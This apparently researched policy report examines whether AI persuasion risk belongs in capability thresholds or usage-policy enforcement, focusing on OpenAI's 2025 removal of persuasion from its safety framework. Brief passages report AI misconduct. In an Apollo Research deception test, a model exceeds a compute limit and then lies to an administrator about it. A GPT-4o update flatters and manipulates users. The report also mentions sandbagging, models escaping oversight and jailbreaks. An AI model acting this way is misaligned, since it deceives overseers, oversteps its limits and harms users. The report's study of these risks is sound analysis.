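# Whether persuasion risk belongs in capability thresholds or in usage policy enforcement

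## Capability thresholds, usage policies and the harms of persuasion

Persuasion means changing what people believe or do by communicating with them, whether by fair or unfair means. AI chatbots can persuade people, and their developers have two main ways to guard against any resulting harm. One is to set a capability threshold in advance, a level of ability at which the developer must add safeguards to a model or hold it back. The other is usage policy enforcement after release, in which the developer forbids certain uses, then detects and stops users who attempt them.

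Three leading developers handle persuasion risk differently. OpenAI had a persuasion threshold until April 2025, when it moved persuasion to its usage policies. That September, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning influence that deceives people or exploits their weaknesses and leaves them or others worse off. Anthropic has kept persuasion out of its scaling policy, which contains its thresholds.

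Other companies also disagree. The research organisation METR compared the policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, most often for biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Only Google DeepMind and Nvidia listed manipulation as a threat, and Nvidia's policy has no thresholds. OpenAI lists harmful manipulation as a risk in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law, but the framework defines no levels for it.

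### How a capability threshold works

Biological weapons are the clearest example of the method. The developer starts from a threat model, an account of who might use an AI model to cause a catastrophe and by what steps. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, describes two ways to build one in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Analysts can begin with a catastrophe, such as the use of a biological weapon, and work back to the help an AI model might give, or they can begin with what a model can do and ask where that might lead. In biology the main worry is about people who want to do harm but lack the skill. Few groups have had the means to make biological weapons, and a model that supplied expert guidance could increase their number.

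Developers use the threat model to set a capability level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its "High" threshold where a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the field, and the help must go beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. The next threshold, "Critical", applies where a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could do all the engineering work on a threat without a human. OpenAI ties these thresholds to severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Other developers set a similar first threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes a convergence on "non-expert uplift", the extra help a model gives to someone without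 specialist training.

OpenAI then tests the model with questions about creating a biological threat, from the first idea to its release, including how to troubleshoot laboratory work. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, to learn how much a determined attacker could extract. Automated tests come first. If the scores pass a level that OpenAI chose beforehand, or if doubts remain, the company can order slower studies, such as trials in a real laboratory. Even then, it treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it.

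The company cannot release a model that crosses the High threshold until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. Staff write a report that describes each route to severe harm, the safeguards that block it, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the report and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and the board of directors can reverse the decision. A model that crosses the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development.

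Such thresholds can change what a company does. In August 2026, early evidence suggested that Astra, then an unreleased OpenAI model, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused one form of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for the slowdown, the evidence about Astra and a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. The company confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

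Capability thresholds depend on a measurable ability that tracks the harm, and OpenAI requires one before it sets a threshold. In biology the link is plausible. An attacker who cannot get a pathogen to grow has no weapon, so a model's skill at solving that problem is evidence of the danger the model adds. The evidence is indirect because nobody can stage a real attack as a test.

The Frontier Model Forum also lists features that make a risk suitable for a capability threshold. The model should add danger beyond what existing tools allow, the harm should be severe and large in scale, and there should be a credible path to it. The harm should also be sudden or irreversible, which is why developers check for it before release, since without warning they would have no time to respond.

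### How usage policy enforcement works

Enforcement starts from a rule instead of a measurement. OpenAI, for instance, forbids the use of its tools for political campaigning or lobbying. The developer trains the model to refuse requests that break the rule. Refusals sometimes fail, often because users find a jailbreak, a way of asking that gets round the training. Auxiliary AI models therefore scan requests, answers and patterns of use across many conversations. They block some exchanges automatically and pass others to human reviewers. Investigators can then examine an account's activity, and the company can ban a user or a whole organisation and, in serious cases, alert the police.

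OpenAI lists these layers as safeguards for models above its High threshold, so the two methods share most of their tools. But a threshold requires the developer to show before release that refusals, monitoring and bans will work, and to withhold the model if they won't. Under enforcement alone, no finding about a model's persuasive ability can delay its release.

A developer can enforce a usage policy only against misuse it can detect. It sees the request and the answer, but not where the text goes next. A request for twenty short posts about rising rents might come from a tenants' group or from a foreign agency running accounts that pose as local residents. Investigators can look for other signs, such as links between accounts, but a careful operator leaves few. The volume of conversations also makes misuse harder to detect. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive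 Generative AI* (2024), El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues point out that a vast quantity of conversations gets no human review, and treat this as a reason for precaution.

Enforcing a usage policy also requires the developer to control access to the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can close a user's account, but once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can run a copy without the company's knowledge, and a ban has no effect. Competition also weakens bans, because a banned user can go to another supplier. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. This growth also weakens voluntary capability thresholds, since each binds only the developer that adopts it.

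### Persuasion and manipulation

Under either method, the developer has to decide which kinds of persuasion to worry about. El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, divide persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's ability to decide for themselves. It includes deception, which plants a false belief.

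The researchers concede that the distinction is hard to apply in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames a client about their body. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

Persuasion by fair means can still have bad results. Sound advice to give a child a nutritious meal can cause harm if the parent doesn't know the child is allergic to it. Conversely, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) gives the example of organ donor forms, where changing the default answer greatly increases registrations because people tend to leave defaults alone. Some would call this beneficial manipulation, while others would object that it bypasses people's judgement.

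Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) separate process harm from outcome harm in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Process harm is the wrong of subverting someone's reasoning, whether or not the attempt works. Outcome harm occurs only if the person changes a belief or an action to their detriment. They study process harm through propensity, or how often a model uses manipulative means, and outcome harm through efficacy, or how much people change their beliefs or actions after talking to it.

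Efficacy doesn't distinguish good arguments from tricks. A person who changes their mind may have responded to either or both, so the researchers call their measure "persuasive" efficacy rather than manipulative efficacy. A threshold based on efficacy alone would flag a model that is merely good at explaining things. A usage rule can avoid this problem by banning a whole activity, such as political campaigning, but this also bans honest campaigning.

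### Three kinds of harm

Debates about AI persuasion conflate harms that differ in who causes them and how many people they affect. The most familiar is mass influence on opinion, in which a government or political group uses a model to write posts, articles and comments, often publishing them through fake accounts. A coordinated, deceptive campaign of this kind is called an influence operation. Any one message may have very little effect, but together the messages may change an election result or, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns, reduce public trust in sources of information.

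Manipulation can also target one person in a high-stakes position, such as an official with authority over weapons or an engineer who controls access to a computer system. A single success may be enough to cause a disaster. The manipulator may also be an AI, and the same report considers AI systems that have escaped human control and manipulate people to evade oversight. OpenAI lists social engineering, or tricking people into giving access or information, among the things a model might need to carry out a long attack without human direction. This harm has much in common with the biological case, since both involve an attacker, a target and a chain of steps that a developer can try to test.

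The person at risk may also be the user. People turn to chatbots for company and advice over weeks or months, and El-Sayed and colleagues argue that long exchanges can influence users in small steps they may not notice. They cite a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot that reportedly encouraged him to do so. A single reported case doesn't show how common such harm is, but it does reveal a gap in enforcement. Account bans are meant to stop users who harm others. When the user is the victim and no malicious actor is behind the chatbot, the developer has nobody to ban and must address the harm through how it designs and trains the model.

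### Diffuse harm

Diffuse harm consists of small effects on many people that are visible only in total. Suppose a chatbot with 50 million users in one country changes the vote of one user in a thousand. Those 50,000 votes could decide a close election, even if no single conversation looked alarming. In a trial with 2,000 people, the same rate would change two votes, and chance variation would hide the effect. Akbulut and colleagues accept that low-level harm to individuals may amount to large-scale harm to society.

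The choice between thresholds and enforcement depends largely on how much of the danger is diffuse. A threshold works best where one use of a dangerous ability can cause the whole harm, because a test of the model then examines most of what matters. The size of a diffuse harm depends just as much on how many people use the model, for how long and for what purpose, and a developer can only guess at these before release. Definitions of serious harm can also be hard to apply to diffuse harms. The risks that OpenAI covers in its governance framework include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, but a slow shift in public opinion is not a single incident.

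Small effects can also accumulate from one model to the next, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". If developers compare each new model only with what is already available, they may approve a series of minor increases in risk that add up to a large one.

Slow harm leaves time to respond after release, which an epidemic might not. Enforcement can use that time when someone is directing the harm, as in an influence operation, because investigators can close any accounts they find. But when the harm comes from small effects across millions of ordinary conversations that break no rules, there is no account to close, and the developer will learn of the harm only if someone measures beliefs or well-being across the user base.

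## OpenAI's persuasion category and its removal in April 2025

OpenAI began tracking persuasion in December 2023, when the first version of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, included it as one of four risk categories. The others were cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act without human direction, for example by copying itself to other computers or carrying out AI research. OpenAI called the four categories a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably foresee. It defined a catastrophe as hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm or death for many people.

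The persuasion category included OpenAI's tests for deception and social engineering, so it took in fraudsters and spies as well as propagandists.

### The four levels of 2023

Strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, such as a campaigner talking to one voter at a time or a team polishing a podcast. OpenAI's main concern was that a model could produce persuasion up to its own level of skill at almost no cost. OpenAI therefore rated each model by the kind of human persuasion it could match.

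| Level | What the model can produce | OpenAI's reason for the level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Content about as persuasive as a low-quality article | Such articles are very common and have little impact |
| Medium | Content about as persuasive as typical human work, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source or a conversation with an ordinary person | The model would help biased journalism, voter turnout campaigns, scams and targeted phishing, much like a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
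| High | Content about as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | The model could dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes |
| Critical | Content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | The model would be a superhuman threat, useful for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI gave no example of a country-wide change agent. The phrase suggests someone like the leader of a national movement, but such leaders also persuade through fame, organisation and timing, which a model's text lacks. The company said the upper levels in all four categories were speculative and that it expected to refine them.

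OpenAI scored each model twice, before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if the score with safeguards was medium or lower in every category, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower. A model that first scored high could therefore still be released if safeguards lowered its score to medium, and OpenAI suggested that offering the model only to trusted parties might be enough to do this.

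This rule let through every model with a medium rating. By OpenAI's account, such a model could already help scammers and give political campaigns a cheap workforce, so even in 2023 the company depended on its usage policies to control those harms. The threshold applied only to the much stronger persuasion of the top two levels. The medium level was also so wide that a model might improve from an average op-ed writer to an excellent speechwriter and keep the same rating.

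The levels also described how persuasive a model's messages were without accounting for their number, which caused much of the danger. Two models that wrote equally persuasive op-eds would get the same rating even if one had a hundred times as many users.

### Whether the category held back a product

OpenAI's best-documented persuasion rating appeared in its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), seven weeks before the company dropped the category. Deep research is a tool that searches the web in many steps and writes up what it finds. Staff tested the version they planned to launch and a research version without the extra safety training. Each test's score indicated a risk level, and the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and set the final ratings.

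The group rated deep research medium in all four categories. OpenAI noted that no earlier model had reached medium in cybersecurity, which suggests earlier models had already reached it in the other three. The persuasion rating did not stop the launch because the rule allowed models rated medium to launch.

OpenAI launched deep research in ChatGPT but not through its API, which lets outside developers build a model into their own software. The wording of an OpenAI paper implied that persuasion risk was the reason. That would have been an understandable concern, since an API also lets a propagandist generate messages automatically and in bulk. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI then called the wording a mistake and corrected the paper to separate its persuasion research from the API decision. The Decoder, in *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models*, reported that developers later got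 access to deep research versions of o3 and o4-mini.

If OpenAI's correction is accurate, the persuasion category is not known to have held back a product. The other categories had not stopped a release either. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that, until then, its models' limitations had given it confidence that they were safe to release in all the areas it tracked. OpenAI still kept the biology and cybersecurity categories.

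### The criteria of version 2

OpenAI published version 2 of the framework on 15 April 2025 and cut the tracked categories to three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which had been part of model autonomy. It also removed the low and medium levels, saying they had played no part in how the framework operated.

OpenAI made its definition of the harm that counts slightly stricter, requiring thousands of victims instead of "many individuals" and leaving the economic figure unchanged. It set the threshold high so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and left smaller harms to the rest of its safety work. But persuasion had qualified under a very similar definition in 2023, so the new wording can hardly explain the removal by itself.

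The larger change was a formal test for inclusion. In 2023 OpenAI had chosen its categories by a broad judgement about possible catastrophes. Under version 2 it tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

- Plausible: it is possible to identify a causal path by which frontier AI would enable a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
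- Severe: a plausible threat model in the area leads to harm of the size defined above.
- Net new: without frontier AI, existing tools such as those of 2021 could not bring about the outcome at that scale, for that cost or in the hands of that actor.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm as soon as it occurs, or it is inevitable because no feasible measure can put it right.

A risk must meet all of these criteria to qualify. OpenAI credits Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, a similar policy, as a partial source for the list. The criteria also resemble the features that the Frontier Model Forum considers suitable for capability thresholds, so OpenAI was moving towards a view that other developers shared.

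### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI explained the removal in a single paragraph, most of which describes its other work on persuasion. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, forbids using its products to manipulate political views, and OpenAI builds safeguards to support that rule. The company continues to study how models persuade people and form relationships with them, including the effects on emotional well-being. It also investigates misuse, such as influence operations. OpenAI's list of changes also mentions its ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying.

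OpenAI believes that many of the challenges of AI persuasion "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". As its contribution, it cites its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry body that develops technical records of where media came from, and its support for bills in Florida and California on the provenance of AI content.

OpenAI says it removed persuasion because the framework is for risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". The company's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), repeats where persuasion would be handled but adds nothing about why it was removed.

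The replacement measures mostly concern politics. In 2023 OpenAI was also worried about scams, targeted phishing and the extraction of secrets. It mentions none of these in its explanation, although its misuse investigations may well cover them. Provenance records help people check whether a video is real, but they do much less for someone persuaded by a chatbot, because that person usually knows an AI wrote the words.

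The need for societal solutions is also a weaker reason for removing persuasion than it appears, because the risks OpenAI still tracks need them too. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue. Persuasion clearly does need a societal response, since schools, courts, election officials and news organisations can do things that no AI company can. But version 2 also includes societal measures for other risks, alongside their thresholds. These are contributions to public policy and pandemic preparedness for the most dangerous biological capabilities, and better defence policies for cybersecurity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, likewise accepts that persuasion needs a societal response but denies that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility.

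### Persuasion against the five criteria

OpenAI does not say which criterion persuasion fails, and the only way to try to identify it is to apply the criteria one at a time. The failed criterion determines what evidence could lead OpenAI to restore the category.

Plausibility is the easiest criterion to satisfy because it requires only an identifiable path to severe harm. OpenAI had outlined two in 2023, one through national elections and one through individuals whom a model might persuade to reveal secrets. The second could lead to severe harm in only a few steps if the individual had authority over weapons.

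The sketches are incomplete, however. OpenAI never explained how a manipulated election would lead to thousands of deaths, and voters who see propaganda also hear from opponents, journalists and friends. But severe harm from persuasion is plausible by the standard OpenAI applies to AI self-improvement. The company tracks that capability because a rapid acceleration in AI research could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences", and it does not describe the steps that would lead to any particular disaster.

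Measurability is a more serious problem, because the criterion requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. Researchers can measure whether someone's opinion changes straight after a conversation, and OpenAI's tests were good enough to support a rating in February 2025. But that change may fade within weeks, and its effect on an election depends on how many voters the model reaches, whether they were undecided and how the other side responds.

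The upper levels of the 2023 scale were even harder to test. Researchers have no standard country-wide change agent to compare a model with, and they could not ethically try to get participants to seriously harm their own interests. Biology tests are also indirect, but they measure skills an attacker needs. Mass persuasion has no obvious equivalent, because a mediocre message may do more damage than a brilliant one if it reaches the right people. OpenAI's announcement describes its tracked categories as areas with "mature evaluations", which may be a hint that it thought persuasion lacked them.

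Version 2's definition of severe harm excludes a stolen election unless violence or economic collapse follows, though most people would consider such an election a grave harm. The effect on "elections and democratic outcomes", which was OpenAI's main reason for the high level in 2023, therefore does not count as severe on its own.

Other kinds of persuasion fit the definition better. Propaganda has helped cause wars and massacres, and a model that made it much more effective could contribute to thousands of deaths. Losses from fraud could add up across many cases, since version 2 does not require them to come from a single incident, but if each victim lost $1,000, it would take 200 million victims to reach $200 billion. Deceiving one powerful person could cause severe harm more directly, but the persuasion would then probably be one step in a cyberattack or an attack with weapons, and OpenAI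 could argue that its other categories already cover the worst cases.

Persuasion could meet the net new criterion, even though demagogues and propaganda ministries managed without AI and the high level used a human being as its benchmark. OpenAI's wording also covers outcomes that were impossible at the same cost or for the same actor, and cost was its original reason for worrying about persuasion. Holding a ten-minute conversation with each of ten million voters would take human staff about 1.7 million hours, or more than 800 people working full time for a year. In 2021, a government or a rich political party could have paid for that, but a small extremist group could not. A cheap, persuasive model might put it within such a group's reach. The critical level would be net new for everyone, since no human can persuade nearly everyone to act against their own interest.

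The last criterion requires harm that is immediate or beyond repair. Most influence on public opinion builds up over months, and people can answer it with corrections, investigations and better arguments. But some of the results are much harder to undo. Countries rarely rerun an election after discovering a propaganda campaign, a government that wins power this way might dismantle the means of removing it, and nobody can take back a secret once an enemy has it. OpenAI did not require certainty on this point for AI self-improvement, which it described as only "potentially irremediable". The worst forms of persuasion could meet that standard, though the most common forms could not.

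Much of the difficulty arises because the old category combined harms that fail OpenAI's criteria for different reasons. Mass political influence is hard to measure in the required way and mostly falls outside the definition of severe harm. Manipulating one powerful person can cause severe, sudden harm, and developers can simulate parts of it, but it overlaps with other categories. OpenAI could have split persuasion along these lines, as it split model autonomy, and judged each part separately.

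The gap in OpenAI's explanation also makes the decision hard to revisit. If OpenAI thinks persuasion cannot be measured, a better test could justify restoring the category. If it thinks the harm is not severe, a better test would not help, and critics would need to show that persuasion could lead to mass death or economic disaster, or convince OpenAI to count damage to democracy as severe harm. Under the 2023 rules, a team proposing a change to the framework had to summarise the evidence for and against it for the Safety Advisory Group. If anyone wrote such a summary for persuasion, the public explanation does not include it.

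### Why persuasion did not become a Research Category

Version 2 also created Research Categories, an intermediate status for capabilities that do not meet the five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI promises to develop threat models for these capabilities, improve how it measures them and publish summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group receives regular reviews of each category and considers whether the evidence justifies changing the framework.

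There are five Research Categories. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Sandbagging means performing worse in tests than in real use, which would hide a model's true abilities. Autonomous replication and adaptation covers models that could survive, copy themselves and gather resources on their own. A fourth category covers models that undermine their safeguards. The fifth is nuclear and radiological risk, which, like persuasion, was part of a tracked category in 2023.

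OpenAI gave specific reasons for moving nuclear risk. Basic facts about weapon design are public, but the expertise needed to build a working bomb is classified, and a builder would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. No company can study the problem fully without access to classified information. OpenAI therefore kept nuclear risk as a subject of research and planned to consult US national security officials about how to assess it. OpenAI also said that it moved parts of model autonomy because their threat models were not yet mature enough for a tracked category.

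On the face of it, Research Category status would have suited persuasion too. The status is partly for capabilities that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously, and measurement is probably persuasion's weakest point. OpenAI gave nuclear risk this status despite depending on outside institutions, so the need for societal solutions is a poor reason to exclude persuasion. The change would also have added few obligations, since OpenAI says it continues to study persuasive capabilities anyway and the status would not have automatically limited releases. Removing persuasion entirely ended the regular review that might have returned it to the tracked list, along with the promise to publish findings.

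OpenAI may have concluded that persuasion cannot even contribute to severe harm. That would reverse its earlier description of superhuman persuasion as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states, and would need an argument that OpenAI has not published. A simpler explanation may be that OpenAI sorts risks by the remedy it prefers. If staff had already decided to address persuasion through usage policies and monitoring, they may have seen no point in research towards a threshold.

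OpenAI may also have thought it had kept the most dangerous parts of the old category. It now lists social engineering under long-range autonomy and deception under undermining safeguards. This is the most charitable explanation, and it is somewhat convincing for AI systems that manipulate people on their own initiative. But the two categories leave a gap when a human directs the model. A spy who uses a model to win an official's trust over several weeks is not a case of long-range autonomy, because the spy is giving the orders, and the model is not undermining its own safeguards if they fail to stop it. Neither category covers propaganda aimed at the public.

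### Later versions of the framework

OpenAI has not reversed its decision. When it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, it stated that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). In the newer document, OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring after release may address the problem better than testing before release. This is the closest the company has come to explaining why persuasion has no threshold, but it is a view about which remedy works best and does not identify a criterion that persuasion failed to meet.

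OpenAI has been revising the Preparedness Framework since August 2026. After the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra's cyber capabilities, it announced that it would "evolve" the framework to combine its monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described the plan as a rewrite of a document that no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. The announcement covers models that might attack computer systems or escape control, but not persuasion. OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 version when it rated Astra Critical on 1 September, and it does not appear to have published a third version by early December.

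## Whether OpenAI's change was a retreat

Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that several experts praised OpenAI for publishing the new framework voluntarily and for making its risk categories clearer. Others objected to the removal of persuasion from the framework or to weaker promises elsewhere. A company can retreat by testing less, promising less or leaving people less protected, and it may do one of these without the others.

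### The critics' charges

Zvi Mowshowitz made the most detailed case that OpenAI had dropped a known risk without an adequate reason. He had thought persuasion one of the best features of the 2023 framework, partly because other companies' policies lacked it. Of the five criteria for tracking a capability, he thought only the last, that the harm be immediate or beyond repair, could explain why OpenAI removed it. He accepted the logic of that criterion, since a developer has less need to prevent a harm that society can correct. But he argued that people persuaded by a model may not want to correct the harm, and that a model able to persuade almost anyone could also persuade its developer that it lacked that ability.

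OpenAI's best defense is that this danger was remote, but that alone is a poor reason to drop persuasion. OpenAI had rated both deep research and o3-mini only medium for persuasion, a level of risk that Mowshowitz himself would leave to other teams and society at large. But some of the risks OpenAI kept were also remote. In version 2, it set Critical thresholds for all three tracked categories so that it would be ready, even though it stated that it had no model with Critical capabilities of any kind. OpenAI did promise to review the framework at least once a year, so it could restore persuasion later.

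Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are finished models trained further on selected examples. In 2023 OpenAI had promised to test versions of its models that it had fine-tuned for a particular misuse. For persuasion, that might have meant a version trained to write propaganda. Adler also said he was "overall happy" to see an update that nobody had strictly required.

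Adler was largely right about the wording. Version 2 mentions fine-tuning a model for testing only as an example of what to do before releasing the weights. Fine-tuned copies of a model below the High threshold ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to think their abilities have grown significantly. The company's list of changes doesn't mention any reduction. But OpenAI may have to test again if it starts letting customers fine-tune a model, and it still retrains models for its own tests. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) describes tests on "helpful-only" versions, which answer even unsafe requests. This retraining removes the refusals but doesn't teach the model a particular misuse, so it falls short of the 2023 promise. OpenAI did announce the removal of persuasion, both on its website and in the framework.

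Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and two other policy institutes, complained that OpenAI had ignored context. She told Fortune that persuasion might be "existentially dangerous" to children, to people who know little about AI, or in authoritarian states. A model with only average persuasive skill might badly harm a lonely teenager.

But the old category also overlooked such users, since OpenAI rated models by their effect on people in general. The sample tests it outlined in 2023 measured changes in political belief, donations to charity and whether employees would type their passwords into a fake website. One of the tests involved long-term conversation with a digital "friend", but it too measured political belief rather than the user's well-being. Children need protections that depend on who is using the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra, its 2026 flagship,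 states that the model applies age-appropriate limits for users under 18 more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Radsch's point supports such protections more than it supports restoring the old category.

Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue. The article offers no evidence of that motive, and the company had little to gain immediately, since its rules already let it release models with a medium rating. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might downgrade risks just as their systems approached them. We can't tell from the published ratings whether this happened with persuasion, because the medium band was so wide.

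### The defence of usage policies

One AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, whom Goldman and Kahn did not name, thought the terms of service were a reasonable place to deal with disinformation and other malicious persuasion. He argued that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. He also thought it was a vaguer risk than a chemical attack or a cyberattack, with more mixed effects.

Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with chatbots got people to question conspiracy theories. The same persuasive skill might help a model spread them, and a usage policy can forbid that use while still allowing the first.

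This is a good argument against a strict bar on release, because a company should be slow to withhold a useful product over a score that nobody knows how to interpret. It is a weaker argument for ending the ratings, since an imperfect test can still give warning of a sudden jump in ability. It also applies best to the ordinary misuse that the medium level described, and hardly applies to a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

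### Whether the framework guaranteed anything

Another group of critics doubted that the framework bound OpenAI in the first place. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) graded the provisions of version 2 by how strongly each pushes the company to act, with "allow" as the weakest grade and "demand" among the strongest. They then compared the framework's coverage with a standard list of 24 kinds of AI risk.

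They found that OpenAI requests evaluations for parts of only three of the 24 and demands none. For disinformation, fraud, targeted manipulation and over-reliance on AI, the framework only allows evaluation. The chief executive can decide without consulting the Safety Advisory Group, and the researchers doubted that the board's power to reverse those decisions was a robust check.

Their study covers only version 2 of the framework, so it can't show a decline from 2023. The first version already let OpenAI's leaders act without the advisory group, in almost the same words. The researchers also apply a standard that no voluntary policy could meet, since they fault the framework for being only a PDF file. But their conclusion does affect how much OpenAI could have given up. The 2023 bar on releasing highly persuasive models, which the company's leaders rewrote in April 2025, was a public promise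 that they had the power to override or rewrite.

### Commitments before and after

As late as February 2025, OpenAI (2025) repeated its old release rule in an update on voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit. Two months later, OpenAI had dropped the rule without replacing it for persuasion.

| Commitment | Persuasion under the 2023 framework | Persuasion since April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | OpenAI tests models before, during and after training, often enough to catch any non-trivial change in ability | OpenAI says it continues to study persuasion, but sets no tests or schedule |
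| Published rating | System cards give a rating on a four-level scale | OpenAI promises results only for its Tracked Categories |
| Bar on release | OpenAI releases no model that scores above medium after safeguards | No level of persuasive ability blocks a release |
| Responsible body | The Preparedness team tests, the Safety Advisory Group advises, leadership decides and the board can overrule | The framework names no body to review persuasion before release |
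| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the ratings from time to time | The framework provides for none |

OpenAI stopped publishing persuasion ratings immediately. It had included o3-mini's rating in a scorecard, next to the release rule. The system card for o3 and o4-mini, published the day after version 2, rated the models only in the three remaining categories.

That card still covered part of the old category. OpenAI had counted deception tests under persuasion, and it now reported some by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. In one, a model was given a limit of 100 computing credits and told not to change it. The model raised the limit to 500, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the original one. Tests like this show whether a model will lie, but not how well it can change people's minds.

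Six months later, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) included a test of jailbreaks meant to extract abuse, disinformation or hate. ChatGPT's default model avoided forbidden content in 98.1% of cases, up from 96.7% for the August version. The test checks a safeguard that enforcement relies on, but it does not measure how persuasive the disinformation would be if a jailbreak worked.

In an example from the 2023 framework, OpenAI would not release a model with a High persuasion rating until safeguards had lowered the rating and an outside auditor had confirmed the reduction. It would also protect the model from theft by foreign disinformation groups. No similar procedure remains for persuasion.

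Cybersecurity shows what tracking a category can still lead to. OpenAI disclosed its concerns about Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the day after it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. When OpenAI released the model in September, it limited the most powerful cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers, as Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. The framework does not require OpenAI to look for an equally large jump in persuasive ability, or to limit access if it finds one.

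### The flattering GPT-4o update

Nine days after publishing version 2, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* reported that Clement Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face, had shared warnings about psychological manipulation.

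OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During training, the company scores a model's answers in several ways and adjusts the model towards those that score well. For this update it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new score and other changes together weakened the main score, which had limited flattery.

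OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users liked the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. It trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts and launched the update. By Sunday 27 April it could see the mistake. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

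The old persuasion category would probably not have prevented the sycophantic update. It rated how persuasive a model could be, whereas the update changed how the model tended to treat people. Even if OpenAI had run the persuasion tests, a medium rating would have allowed the release. The episode is better evidence about the arrangements that replaced the category, because the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy and the model was sycophantic anyway. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledged in October that the company's production models did not yet fully reflect it. A written rule against political manipulation likewise needs tests to show whether a model obeys it.

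OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over problems such as deception or an unhealthy personality, even if the only evidence is indirect measurements or testers' judgement. This weakens the argument that persuasion is too hard to test before release. If OpenAI can block a flattering model because testers have doubts about it, it could do the same with one that seems unusually good at manipulating people.

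### Tests for emotional reliance

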